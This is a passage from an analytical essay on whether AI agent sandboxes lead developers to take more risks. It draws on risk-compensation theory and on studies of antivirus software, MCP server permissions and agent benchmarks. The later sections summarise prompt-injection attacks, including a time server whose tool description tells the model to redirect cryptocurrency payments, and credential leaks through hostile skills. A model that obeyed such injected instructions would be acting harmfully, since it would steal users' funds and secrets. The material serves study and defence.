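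A run of clean trials is also weak evidence about tools in general. Suppose the developer has tried 20 tools and nothing has gone wrong. If 0.2% of tools were harmful, and she could always tell, she would have a 96% chance of this result. If 2% were harmful, the chance would still be 67%. Her record therefore does little to distinguish a safe registry from one ten times as dangerous. She may still come away feeling that strangers' tools are usually fine, and that impression could affect her next decision to promote a tool more than any calculation.

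### When the sandbox lets through more than she thinks

She decides using her estimate of r, so if the estimate is too low, she may accept tools that lose money on average. Suppose she thinks r is 0.1 and it is really 0.5. She would expect to gain $5,500 from a hundred trials at a p of 1%, but she would lose $2,500 on average. She would also accept tools with a p of up to 3.75%, when the correct limit is 0.75%.

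A sandbox can have a high r even if its boundary has no fault. When files leaked from Cowork through an approved address, Anthropic's summary was "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." For the files in the shared folder, r was close to 1 no matter how strong the virtual machine was.

Her own choices also partly determine r, and she may raise it without noticing. She might replace the invented customer records with a few thousand real ones to test whether the database server copes with messy data, or open the network to get a stalled installation to finish. Both are small, reasonable ways to improve the trial, but if she doesn't revise her estimate of r, she will be relying on protection the sandbox no longer provides.

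### Losses that other people bear

In the model, the developer bears any harm the tool does, but if the tool leaks customer records, most of the harm falls on the customers and her employer.

Suppose she bears a tenth of the loss. If she considered only her own interests, she would try a tool on her laptop when its p was below 4%, ten times the limit that takes everyone's losses into account. In a sandbox her limit would be 37.5%, so she would try almost anything. She would also have less reason to use the sandbox. At a p of 0.2%, isolating a tool saves an average of $36 across everyone affected, but she gets only $3.60 of that, and the sandbox costs her $5 to set up. Her employer could therefore end up with more trials and fewer sandboxes than it would choose.

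Economists call such costs to other people externalities. Jardine, Leverett and Geer explain in *Hezah! Ransomware* how externalities weaken computer security. If criminals take over someone's computer and use it to flood a website with traffic, the website may lose a great deal, but the owner loses only a little processing power and so has little reason to pay for a clean-up. A person whose details leak from a company's database also has little reason to pay for a remedy, since the company and its insurers absorb most of the cost. Ransomware is different because it locks the victim's own files, so the victim has to pay the ransom, restore the files or give up the machine.

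To find out whether this difference affects people's plans, Jardine and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in the United States in 2020. They asked how much money, time and effort respondents meant to put into security, and compared similar people with and without a recent incident. Those who reported ransomware in the past year scored almost half a standard deviation higher, while those who reported a data breach scored about the same as people who had had neither. This fits the theory but isn't strong evidence for it. Only 93 people were in the ransomware group, the survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and ransomware may simply frighten people more than a letter about a breach does.

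A sandboxed trial on invented records can hurt few people besides the developer, but a tool promoted out of the sandbox often has access to other people's data. A developer who decides to promote a tool may therefore take a risk that falls partly on others. An employer can correct this by giving the decision to someone else or by making the developer's team pay for the clean-up. It has much less reason to interfere with the trials.

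### Peltzman and driving intensity

In the model, the developer responds to protection by taking more risks, which is known as risk compensation. Economists and psychologists have argued for half a century about whether people do this, mostly using cars as the example. In a lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund describes the idea as people "using up" the safety that a device gives them.

The economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment that the American government began to require in cars in the 1960s. In his account, drivers choose between safety and "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and anything else they can get by giving up some safety. A seat belt makes a crash less likely to kill the driver, so intense driving becomes less dangerous and drivers tend to do more of it. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) concluded that the rules had made accidents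 less harmful to drivers and had prompted them to take more risks.

LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation* turns this into a short calculation. Let driving intensity equal S × the accident risk, where S is the quality of the car's safety features, and let the driver's satisfaction equal (1 − risk) × intensity. Satisfaction is then S × risk × (1 − risk), which is greatest when the risk is 50%, whatever the value of S. If S doubles, the driver doubles the intensity and the risk stays at 50%. An engineer who assumed that people would drive as before would have expected the risk to halve.

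That result depends on the formula chosen to represent satisfaction, and according to LibreTexts, the risk could fall with other preferences. Theory alone doesn't determine how much of the protection people offset by taking more risk. Peltzman estimated that drivers had offset practically all of it, but the size of the effect is still in dispute. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called his early work "primitive" but stood by the theory.

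For a developer with a sandbox, intensity could mean trying more tools, choosing less familiar publishers, giving the tools real records, or promoting them with fewer checks. None of this is irrational if she knows the risks and bears the losses, because the sandbox lowers the risk of doing something she values. It becomes a problem when other people bear some of the losses. Peltzman's time-series data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars at the expense of pedestrians, whom seat belts don't protect. Similarly, a sandbox that keeps a tool away from her laptop does little to protect the customers whose records she has copied into the sandbox.

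### Wilde and the fixed level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982) went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, arguing that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk people are willing to accept. He called this the target level of risk. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the theory to a thermostat. In this account, people compare the risk they perceive with their target and become more or less careful until the two match. The resulting accidents then change how much risk they perceive, often after a delay. Other influences can change the accident rate for a while, as a draught cools a house, but only a new target changes the average rate.

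One example in the encyclopaedia is a cigarette that is half as deadly. If smokers want to stay as healthy as before, and nothing else restrains them, they will smoke twice as many.

Vrolix (2006) points out in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that Peltzman's theory leaves the size of the response open, whereas Wilde's makes it virtually complete. In the model of the developer, her ten trials without a sandbox carried an expected loss of $400. If that was her target, as in Wilde's theory, she would stop after 20 sandboxed trials, each with an expected loss of $20, and forgo another $4,400 in value from the other 80 tools. If she weighed costs and benefits instead, as in Peltzman's theory, she would run all hundred trials, and her expected losses would rise to five times their old level. Wilde's theory can therefore predict less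 total damage than Peltzman's, even though it is pessimistic about safety devices.

The gap narrows if people set their risk targets by weighing costs and benefits, as Wilde says they do. He denies only that a technical protection changes the target. Vrolix reports the common objections that the theory doesn't explain in detail how people arrive at their targets and gives no way to measure them. Without a separate measurement, a researcher could say that people wanted whatever level of risk they ended up with.

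The theory is also harder to apply to software because it depends on people learning how much risk they are taking. Drivers hear about crashes, but a developer whose password has been copied may never find out, or may find out months later and blame something else. The ILO Encyclopaedia allows for a lasting gap between actual and target risk when people consistently misjudge the danger. Undetected theft seems likely to cause such misjudgment, so even a developer with a firm target might exceed it for years.

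### Taking more risk by mistake

Neither theory requires people to misjudge how well a device protects them, but *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) models people who do. They choose the balance of risk and reward that suits them, as Peltzman's drivers do, but they underestimate the risk, and by more at middling levels than at very low or very high ones. They therefore take on more risk than they intended. In this model, a regulator can sometimes help by making the surroundings less safe. If the change pushes people towards levels of risk that they judge more accurately, they can gain more from better decisions than they lose from poorer protection.

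Whether people notice a safeguard also affects how they respond to it. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage drivers to go faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which don't, because drivers can't feel the difference. A sandbox that a software company quietly turns on for everyone resembles the windscreen. A sandbox that a developer starts in order to test a stranger's program is more like the brakes, since she relies on it when deciding to run the program.

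The remedy depends on why she takes the extra risk. If the risk is worth taking and only her own money is at stake, nothing needs fixing. If she is returning to a target level of risk, Wilde's advice would be to lower that target, for example by rewarding teams that go without incidents, because she would respond to any further protection by taking more risk. If she has misjudged the sandbox, someone needs to correct her or repair the boundary.

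Claude Code's built-in sandbox could easily cause the last problem because it doesn't cover local MCP servers. Suppose the developer turns it on, assumes that r is 0.1, and installs a server with a 1% chance of being harmful. She expects to gain $55, but r is actually 1 for this server, so she loses $125 on average. Without the sandbox, she would have turned the server down and lost nothing. She would be better off if Anthropic removed the sandbox, but a clear warning that the server runs outside it would be cheaper and would keep the protection the sandbox does give her.

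## Whether earlier protections made people take more risks

Theory alone can't settle how much of a protection's benefit people offset by taking more risks, so researchers have tried to measure it. They have studied users of antivirus software, two-factor logins and cyber insurance, as well as people working on a roof. None of these studies tested a sandbox for AI agents. They can show whether people who feel protected tend to take more risks, but not how many more tools the developer would try or how many she would promote unchecked. In *Risk homeostasis in information security*, Renaud and Warkentin (2017) discuss how hard it is to confirm that this effect even exists in computing.

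### Antivirus users and their incidents

Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, surveyed 1,072 people to test a revised version of Wilde's theory. In this version, a new security product can leave its users worse off at first and make little or no difference in the long run. Jardine tested four predictions, and his estimates fitted all of them:

- People who used commercial antivirus software were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year.
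- Non-users who saw more danger in various email habits were somewhat less likely to report an incident. Among antivirus users, seeing more danger made no such difference.
- The antivirus users' disadvantage shrank by about 7 percentage points with each year of use.
- After five years of use, Jardine could no longer distinguish users from non-users in how their chance of reporting an incident varied with the danger they saw in email.

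The first result could reflect reverse causation, since people may buy antivirus software because they have had an incident. In Jardine's later survey with two colleagues, ransomware victims intended to put more into security. Antivirus software may also alert its users to attacks that people without it never notice. Jardine reports that the difference remained after he corrected for reverse causation and for "informational mechanisms", which presumably include such alerts. But such corrections depend on assumptions, and he claims only to have tested the "preliminary plausibility" of his predictions.

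The fading effect matters for agent sandboxes because they are new. Anthropic added one to Claude Code only in 2025, so nearly all its users are still in the period when, by Jardine's estimates, a protection does the most harm. One explanation for the fading is that incidents teach people how little the product protects them. If so, developers using sandboxes may learn more slowly, because a stolen password often leaves no visible sign. Another explanation is that dissatisfied customers stop paying, so the long-term users who remain are those who had little trouble.

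Pearman, Kumar and colleagues, in *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, studied whether antivirus software makes people careless, in which case its users might visit more unsafe sites or refuse more updates. They used data from a project that had monitored the computers of more than 200 Windows users for over a year. They also surveyed 249 people, 114 from the same project and 135 from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

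The evidence that antivirus software made people take more risks was weak. Computers with antivirus software were more likely to have operating-system updates fully disabled, and survey respondents who had it were more likely to delay or decline software updates, but neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that people with antivirus software were more likely to have had viruses in the past, which could also be because having a virus led them to install it. Pearman and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that larger samples are needed.

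They also see signs of risk compensation in the respondents' comments. One needed antivirus software because their work took them to websites they didn't fully trust. Another liked to "poke around on the Internet" and wanted something to clean up afterwards. But these people may have already been taking the risks before they bought protection. Similarly, the developer starts a sandbox because she wants to try a stranger's server, which is a sensible use of a sandbox. The comments don't show whether the respondents would have stayed off those websites without the software, which we would need to know to support the adoption claim.

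In *It's All About The Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues studied a situation closer to the developer's. They paid people on Mechanical Turk to download a program and run it for an hour without telling them what it did. The program was harmless and reported which other programs were running on each computer. Of the 766 participants who seemed to have security software, 17.6% also had malware, compared with 11.6% of the 199 who didn't. Christin and colleagues suggest that people with security software take more risks because they trust it blindly.

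The same pattern could appear even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The researchers identified programs only by name, and they think some of the apparent security software was probably malware with a misleading name. A computer with one such program probably has other malware too.

### Detecting threats and limiting damage

Even if antivirus software makes people take more risks, the same risk-taking could have different results in a sandbox. A sandbox limits what any program can do, whereas antivirus software is designed to recognise harmful programs, and any it misses run with the same access they would have had without it.

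A harmful tool with full access to a developer's laptop might cost her $20,000. If antivirus software catches nine such tools in ten, the average loss per harmful tool is $2,000, the same as in a sandbox that lets through a tenth of the damage. If she then feels safe enough to try obscure tools, the software might catch only half of the harmful ones because nobody has reported them yet, and the average loss would rise to $10,000. In the sandbox it would stay at $2,000, as long as the boundary covers the tool and she hasn't put anything more valuable inside.

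The danger of extra trials in a sandbox is probably lower than the antivirus studies suggest, but the danger of moving an unchecked tool out of the sandbox may be higher. Antivirus software usually keeps running after a program goes into regular use, whereas a sandbox stops protecting the developer once she moves the tool out of it.

### How people respond to known risks and costs

Many people will run an unknown program with no special protection. When Christin and colleagues offered people one cent to run a program, 22% of those who viewed the task did so, and 43% did when the payment was a dollar. About 70% of the participants who answered a later survey understood that running unknown programs from the internet was dangerous. For half of the downloads, the program also asked for administrator access, which made newer versions of Windows show a warning, but the warning had no measurable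 effect.

The higher payments attracted people who were more cautious. Those who earned 50 cents or a dollar rated the danger at 2.92 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.43 among those who earned less, and they were more likely to have an up-to-date version of Windows. A developer's incentive is the tool's usefulness instead of a payment, so a promising enough tool could lead even a careful developer to skip the sandbox.

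At least 17 of the 965 people who ran the program, or 1.8%, did so in a virtual machine. They may not have meant it as a precaution, since they could have been Mac or Linux users who needed Windows for the task. Isolation can't explain why the others were willing to run it. If many developers are like them, a sandbox would mostly add safety to trials that would have happened anyway. But the participants were earning small sums on their own computers in 2010, and a developer with access to a company's customer records has more to lose.

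Christin and colleagues also looked at forums where the workers discussed the task. Workers rated the task as legitimate because the payments arrived on time and antivirus software didn't flag the program, although neither fact showed that the program was safe. The developer could make a similar mistake after a trial that revealed no problems.

Unlike these workers, the participants in an experiment reported in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) knew their risk of being hacked. Each had an account at an imitation bank, with up to $5 in real money at stake, and had to log in once a day to keep or earn it. Some started with $5, while others started with $1 and earned more at each login. A script could "hack" an account at random and take everything in it, and the researchers told each participant that the chance of this was 1%, 20% or 50%.

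The researchers then offered participants two-factor authentication, which required a code from a text message at every login. They told them it would prevent either 50% or 90% of the hacking. Of the 150 people recruited, 125 finished the first round and 107 of those finished a second, with newly assigned odds.

About half of participants turned the protection on (51% in the first round and 56% in the second). In the first round, people were more likely to turn it on when the risk was higher or the protection stronger. Those who started with the full $5 also had 2.3 times the odds of turning it on, so people seem to guard money they already have more carefully than money they have yet to earn.

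Redmiles and colleagues judged people's choices by comparing the value of the time spent on two-factor authentication with the average loss it would prevent. By this measure, 48% of first-round choices and 58% of second-round choices were right. In the first round, 63% of people chose correctly in the highest-risk conditions but only 33% in the lowest-risk ones, where the protection saved an average of 2.5 cents and wasn't worth the time. The other two-thirds were too cautious and turned it on anyway.

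People also tended to repeat their first choice, which alone explained about 35% of the variation in second-round choices. Redmiles and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, a tendency to stay with one's first decision, though cautious people may just have remained cautious. If anchoring is the reason, whether the developer first tries an agent in a sandbox or on her laptop could affect her later choices.

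The experiment offered one limited test of risk compensation. Participants chose a password before they heard about two-factor authentication. If they had treated the two as substitutes, those with weak passwords should have been more likely to turn on two-factor authentication, but Redmiles and colleagues found no such link. This is weak evidence against compensation because the script chose its victims at random, so a strong password couldn't lower the risk. Participants who understood this had no reason to trade one protection for the other.

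Overall, the results suggest that people respond to risks and costs stated in numbers, though often imperfectly. But nobody can give the developer numbers for how likely an unknown server is to be harmful, or what share of the damage her settings would let through.

### Guardrails on a virtual roof

The clearest controlled demonstration of risk compensation comes from construction. *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* (de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants installed shingles on a real sloping roof while virtual reality made them feel that they were 20 feet above the ground. The researchers tracked their movements under three levels of protection. With guardrails and a fall-arrest system, which catches a falling worker, participants' risk-taking rose by as much as 55%, as they stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and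 spent more time at risk of falling.

The researchers decided which protection participants had, so the result can't be due to risk-takers choosing more equipment, which is the problem with the antivirus surveys. But the participants were students standing in for unskilled workers, not experienced roofers, according to the original study as quoted in Roofing Contractor's *Roofers Take More Risks When Using Additional Safety Gear*. They must also have known that they couldn't fall 20 feet. And a roofer can see a guardrail and the edge behind it, whereas the developer can't see which files and addresses a tool can reach.

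The 55% is an increase in risky behaviour, not injuries, and people can take more risks and still be safer overall. Suppose the developer responded to a sandbox by running 55% more trials, all equally dangerous. Her total losses during trials would still fall if the sandbox let through less than about 65% of the damage. If it let through a tenth, they would fall by about 84%. If the sandbox didn't cover the tool, her losses would rise by 55%. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, for example, doesn't cover local MCP servers.

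### People who stayed careful

Other researchers have found that protected people take no more risks, or even take fewer. *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour* (Gómez, Branley-Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment with 4,800 people in four countries. Participants could buy protection and insurance against cyberattacks, and the researchers then observed how securely they behaved online. Insured participants kept up their security practices or improved them, so they didn't show moral hazard, the usual worry that people take less care when someone else will pay for their losses. People also often bought more insurance and protection than made economic sense.

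Insurance is more like a sandbox than antivirus software is, in that it reduces the loss from a successful attack instead of trying to detect the attack. The result is therefore encouraging for the developer. But participants chose whether to buy insurance, and cautious people may have been more likely to buy it. That could hide some risk compensation, just as risk-takers' interest in antivirus software could create the appearance of risk compensation where there is none.

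de la Garza and colleagues give two examples of one safe habit leading to another. Pizza-delivery drivers at one shop helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80% or more of intersections, while managers at another shop imposed the same goal. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who wore masks outdoors where no rule required it also kept a greater distance from others. The masks are weaker evidence, since people who were worried about the virus had a reason to do both.

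De la Garza and colleagues believe that having a choice made the difference. If they are right, a developer who chooses to use a sandbox may also vet more carefully, while one whose employer requires it may feel that the employer has dealt with the risk. But choice can't be enough on its own, because most of the antivirus users in Jardine's survey had presumably chosen their software too, and they still reported more incidents than people without it.

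## Controlled tests of agent sandboxes

Researchers have also tested agent sandboxes directly by attacking them, timing them and watching developers build them. These tests give rough estimates of things the developer has had to guess, such as how much damage gets through a sandbox and how much work it takes to set one up. They can't show whether having a sandbox would lead her to try more tools, because the researchers chose what to run.

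### Permissions for MCP servers

*Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentBound, a system that gives each MCP server a manifest, a short file listing the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. Android uses the same idea, requiring each app to list the phone functions it wants to use, such as the camera.

AgentBound runs the server, without changes to its code, in a Docker container that has no access at first. When the server starts, the user limits each kind of access to something specific, such as a particular folder for reading files or a particular address for using the network. AgentBound then opens only what both the manifest and the user allow.

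Bühler and colleagues had language models draft manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers, and sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers. About three-quarters never replied. Seventeen accepted the draft, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on the 21 developers who accepted or rejected a draft.

In a second, more thorough check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the drafts matched theirs exactly in 28 cases. Most of the differences were permissions that the drafts had left out, which would stop a server from working but wouldn't expose anything. Each researcher spent eight hours on 24 servers, or 20 minutes per server. A developer would probably need longer than that to work out what access an unfamiliar server requires, and the figure doesn't include time spent looking for malicious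 code.

In the drafts, about 83% of popular servers needed network access, 74% needed to read files, and 80% needed to read environment variables, where programs often keep their keys. So at least 37% needed all three. Few popular servers would work in a sandbox that blocked all three, although it would be very safe.

### What AgentBound stopped

The researchers first wrote a server designed to steal the private key a user needs to log in to other computers. Without restrictions, it succeeded. With only the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it anywhere, and with the full restrictions it couldn't read the key at all.

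The next test used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The paper reports that AgentBound stopped all nine attacks on the server's environment (files, the network or other programs). One came from a maps server that looked normal but secretly switched to an attacker's address. AgentBound blocked the connection because the user had approved only the real maps service.

AgentBound stopped a lower share of the servers overall. The researchers excluded one of the 14 as too artificial. Of the other 13, AgentBound stopped eight completely and could not stop four. The remaining server combined several kinds of attack, only some of which AgentBound could prevent.

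The failures occurred because a container limits what a server can reach but not the text it gives the model. One server provided only the time, but its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different tool. This required no extra access for the time server, and the payment tool contacted only its intended service. Two other servers also injected instructions into the model's context. The fourth had an ordinary flaw in how it handled database queries, which an attacker could exploit using only the server's legitimate access.

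The test also leaves out most of the human part of the system. One tester approved all the permissions. The manifests came either from the harmless originals of the malicious servers or from the researchers, who had examined the attack code, so each manifest described roughly what an honest server would need. Bühler and colleagues expect publishers to supply manifests in future, and a dishonest publisher could request more access than that. Drafting the manifest automatically might not help, because a model that reads hostile code could include the access the attack needs. The user would then have to notice that a maps server does not need to read her whole home folder, and nobody tested how often users notice such requests.

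### Three versions of one agent

A sandbox around one server protects less when the agent itself already has broad access. The agent OpenClaw runs continuously on its user's computer, with lasting access to files, passwords and online accounts. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two related agents that are more restricted. NemoClaw runs the agent's control program and its tools under separate user accounts on the same machine. SeClaw goes much further, with an optional Docker sandbox, checks on skills and outgoing messages, and a way to undo changes to files.

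Niu and colleagues tested each version on 406 tasks with each of five language models. The tasks covered malicious skills and plugins, tampering with the agent's memory or settings, leaks of credentials, and prompt injection. Every task ran in a fresh container that held fake passwords and keys. A program then searched nine kinds of output for those passwords and keys, or checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the attack succeeded.

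| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2 | 68.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 45.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| Average | 53.5 | 51.7 | 34.9 |

Separate user accounts lowered the average by only 1.8 percentage points. Many of the attacks never needed to cross the boundary between the accounts. If the agent may read a password file and send email, a hostile skill only has to get it to do one and then the other. Niu and colleagues conclude that coarse separation achieves little unless something also checks individual operations.

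SeClaw did much better on average, partly because it can do less. OpenClaw lets a skill include a plugin, which is code that runs inside the agent's control program. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was in use, because their code never passes through the model. They always failed on SeClaw, which doesn't load such plugins. SeClaw also lacks some of the settings that other attacks try to change. Together, these missing functions made 26 of the 406 tasks impossible, which accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of SeClaw's advantage over OpenClaw.

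Leaving out a dangerous function is a good defence for users who don't need it, but those who need plugins might go back to OpenClaw, where SeClaw's score doesn't apply.

The benefit also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 on SeClaw and Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary OpenClaw had the same attack success rate, 21.9%, so changing the model could help as much as changing the platform. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw raised the success rate of prompt injection from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues attribute this increase to the form SeClaw uses for sending messages, which has required fields. On OpenClaw the model tended to leave passwords out of its messages, but on SeClaw it filled in the fields with the real values.

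Some of SeClaw's defences barely worked. Its protection for the agent's memory reduced the attacks it was meant to prevent by about one percentage point, and its filter for hostile instructions by about six. A developer could not have learned this by comparing products' lists of security features.

### Fake credentials and fixed attacks

The 53.5% average for OpenClaw includes 11 tasks with no attacker, so it is not the chance that a hostile skill succeeds. In those tasks, the user asks the agent to show everything in the project's configuration, and the agent fails if it displays the passwords. That is a real weakness, but it does not come from trying strangers' tools.

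The tasks also put credentials in the agent's workspace, as many working projects do, so they resemble regular use more than a careful trial. If a developer tested a skill in a sandbox that held only invented records, there would be nothing to leak in most of the 146 tasks about leaks.

Fake credentials can show that a password leaked, but not how much harm the leak would cause. A real key might let an attacker delete a company's database, or it might expire after ten minutes. The benchmark's separate security score weights leaks by type, counting database passwords more than application tokens, but it can't measure what an attacker would have done with them. Its Google services are also simulated, so it can't show whether Google would have noticed a suspicious login or blocked a message.

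Both studies also used fixed attacks, so neither tested an attacker who studies a defence and then designs an attack for it. Bühler and colleagues took most of their attacks from collections made for other purposes, and Niu and colleagues ran the same set of generated tasks on all three versions. An attacker who knew that a server could contact only one address would look for a way to misuse that address, as a researcher did with Anthropic's allowlist. The measured success rates are therefore probably too low for an attacker who targets a particular company. They may be more accurate for a thief who publishes one malicious tool and hopes that thousands of people install it without protection.

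### The cost in computer time

A sandbox can now add very little delay. Wang and Zheng timed their own sandbox, Sandlock, on an ordinary Linux computer with 8 GB of memory. A trivial command that prints some text took about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock, about 5 milliseconds longer than without it. Docker took about a quarter of a second, roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock.

A quarter-second delay matters if an agent starts a new container for every command. At 30 commands a minute, Docker would add almost eight seconds to each minute, and Sandlock would add less than a fifth of a second. The delay matters much less for an MCP server, which usually starts once and then keeps running. Bühler and colleagues found that their containers added between about 90 and 430 milliseconds to a server's start, not counting the time to download and install it. After that, each operation took less than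 a millisecond longer on average.

Wang and Zheng measured the slowdown in a longer-running program by sending 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients to Redis, a widely used database. Redis handled about as many requests per second with Sandlock as without protection, but only about 76% as many with Docker.

Docker was faster than Sandlock in one test, which timed a short exchange between two programs on the same machine. If the user's rules name particular internet hosts, Sandlock's supervisor has to check each message, which raised the time from 20 microseconds to 55. Docker added no measurable delay. The difference would hardly matter to an agent, because a single call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

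Wang and Zheng describe their evaluation as preliminary, and the lead author works for the company behind Sandlock. Sandlock passed all ten security checks, which tested, for example, whether a program could read a folder outside its permissions. This confirms that the basic rules work, but it is little evidence that Sandlock would withstand a skilled attacker. Wang and Zheng do not consider flaws in the Linux kernel, and they still recommend microVMs where hostile programs from different customers share a machine.

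Sandlock may also save time after a trial, because it can hold back a program's file changes until the program finishes and then let the user accept or discard them. It can't do this for anything the program has sent over the network.

### The cost in people's time

Setting up a sandbox's rules can take far longer than running the sandbox. Many sandboxes, including Sandlock, rely on seccomp, a Linux filter that controls which system calls a program may make. Users of most products never see this filter, but Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, studied developers who wrote it themselves.

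Seven developers took part, all of whom had used seccomp before, and each received about $250 for a 90-minute session. The main task was to sandbox a 115-line program within an hour. The program checked every two seconds whether a remote server was accepting connections and logged the result to a file. Participants could change the program and look up anything they liked.

Six of the seven participants produced a working sandbox for the same short program. All six sandboxes were different, handling from 9 to 27 system calls. One developer, who had brought about 200 lines of helper code, added 298 lines in all, more than twice the program's length. The participant who failed had copied an example and spent most of the hour trying to understand it.

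Two of the working sandboxes were too strict and blocked the call that the program makes when it stops after an error, because their developers had thought only about normal operation. Two other developers made their sandboxes too loose by recording every system call the program made and permitting them all, including 15 that it didn't need once it was running. An attacker who took over the program could still have started other programs, read files and used the network. Alhindi and Hallett call these sandboxes "somewhat ineffective".

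One of those two developers had asked ChatGPT to write the rules from the recording. ChatGPT's first version allowed everything by default, which the developer noticed and corrected. The corrected version failed within a few minutes, when the program tried to rename its log file. The rules didn't allow renaming because the recording had ended before the program first did it. The developer needed a hint from the researchers to find the cause, and took longer than anyone else who finished.

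Only one participant restricted the details of the calls as well as their type, for example by letting the program write only to its log files and the screen. Others said this wasn't worth the effort, or that the restrictions would break whenever someone changed the program. These objections are reasonable for people who maintain software, but they mean an expert's sandbox may be much looser than it could be.

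Alhindi and Hallett don't claim that their seven participants represent developers in general. Seccomp is much harder to use than the settings in a coding agent, where the developer mostly chooses folders and addresses. But the developer could easily make the same mistake there, by running the tool, seeing what access it requests and allowing all of it. The participants at least had the full code of a short, benign program. A list of everything a stranger's server tried to do might include something harmful, and it would miss anything the server hadn't done yet.

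### Agents that choose their own tools

An agent inside a sandbox can also look for tools. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, tested LLM-in-Sandbox, a system that gives a language model a container with internet access and only three tools, for running shell commands, editing files, and declaring that it has finished. The container comes with Python and a few scientific libraries, and the model has to install or write anything else it needs.

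The researchers gave seven models difficult problems in six areas, once with the container and once without it. Without the container, the models could only write an answer. None of the models had extra training for the test. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Area | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 of 7 | 15.5 | 13.5 |
| Physics | 7 of 7 | 7.6 | None |
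| Chemistry | 6 of 7 | 14.4 | 7.1 |
| Biomedicine | 4 of 7 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Long documents | 6 of 7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Following instructions | 5 of 7 | 14.4 | 11.7 |

Cheng and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that strong models gained consistently across all six areas. GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine, and MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 in following instructions. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, did worse in four areas. It took nearly twice as many steps as the stronger models and made little use of the computer in most of those steps.

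The gains come from giving the models a computer. The test didn't compare a sandboxed computer with an unprotected one, but the models would presumably have done just as well on an ordinary laptop. The sandbox gives people a reason to let the models try, because it limits the harm their mistakes can do.

In one chemistry problem, the model had to answer a question about the properties of some compounds, given their names. It installed a chemistry package, but the package didn't work because it conflicted with another library. The model then installed Java and a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures, and used that instead. In chemistry, 18.4% of the stronger models' steps involved fetching something from outside the sandbox, the highest share of any area.

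No person chose these programs or checked them first. According to its instructions, the model was in a safe, isolated environment and was free to explore. The researchers didn't test whether a model would install less if it were told it was working on someone's own laptop.

Letting the model install its own software also saves a great deal of storage. Developers who test coding agents often prepare a separate container image for each task, with the required software installed, and one such collection takes up 6 terabytes. LLM-in-Sandbox uses a single image of about 1.1 gigabytes for everything. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the large collection is for programming tasks that need particular software, while many of the questions in these six areas need little more than Python. Still, part of the saving does come from letting the agent choose what to install, which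 a person used to do in advance.

Training can make agents more likely to use this freedom. Cheng and colleagues trained the smallest model in the sandbox by rewarding it for correct answers to general questions about documents. Its mathematics score with the container rose from 32.5% to 53.3%. The share of its steps that fetched something from outside rose from 0.8% to 4.1%, but it also took far fewer steps, so the number of downloads per task may not have changed much.

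An agent that finds, installs and tests tools by itself reduces the time the developer spends testing each one, which a sandbox alone doesn't do, so the number of trials no longer depends on how many she has time for. If she deletes the container after each task, a harmful package could do little worse than steal whatever she put in it or corrupt the answer. But if she keeps the container because the agent has finally got everything working, and later gives it real customer records, every package the agent installed goes into regular use with it, including ones she has never heard of.

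## What developers do and say: usage records and surveys

In the tests described so far, researchers chose which tools to run and how to protect them. Usage records show what people choose in their own work, and surveys show how they describe those choices. Nobody collected this evidence to test the two claims about sandboxes, so it matters what each figure counts.

### What the approval figures count

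Anthropic reported in its May 2026 article on containment that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company attributes these rates to approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to each one.

Users can review prompts carefully and still have a high approval rate. If only one prompt in a hundred were for a harmful action, a user who read every word would approve 99% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users pay less attention, or that newer models generate fewer bad commands.

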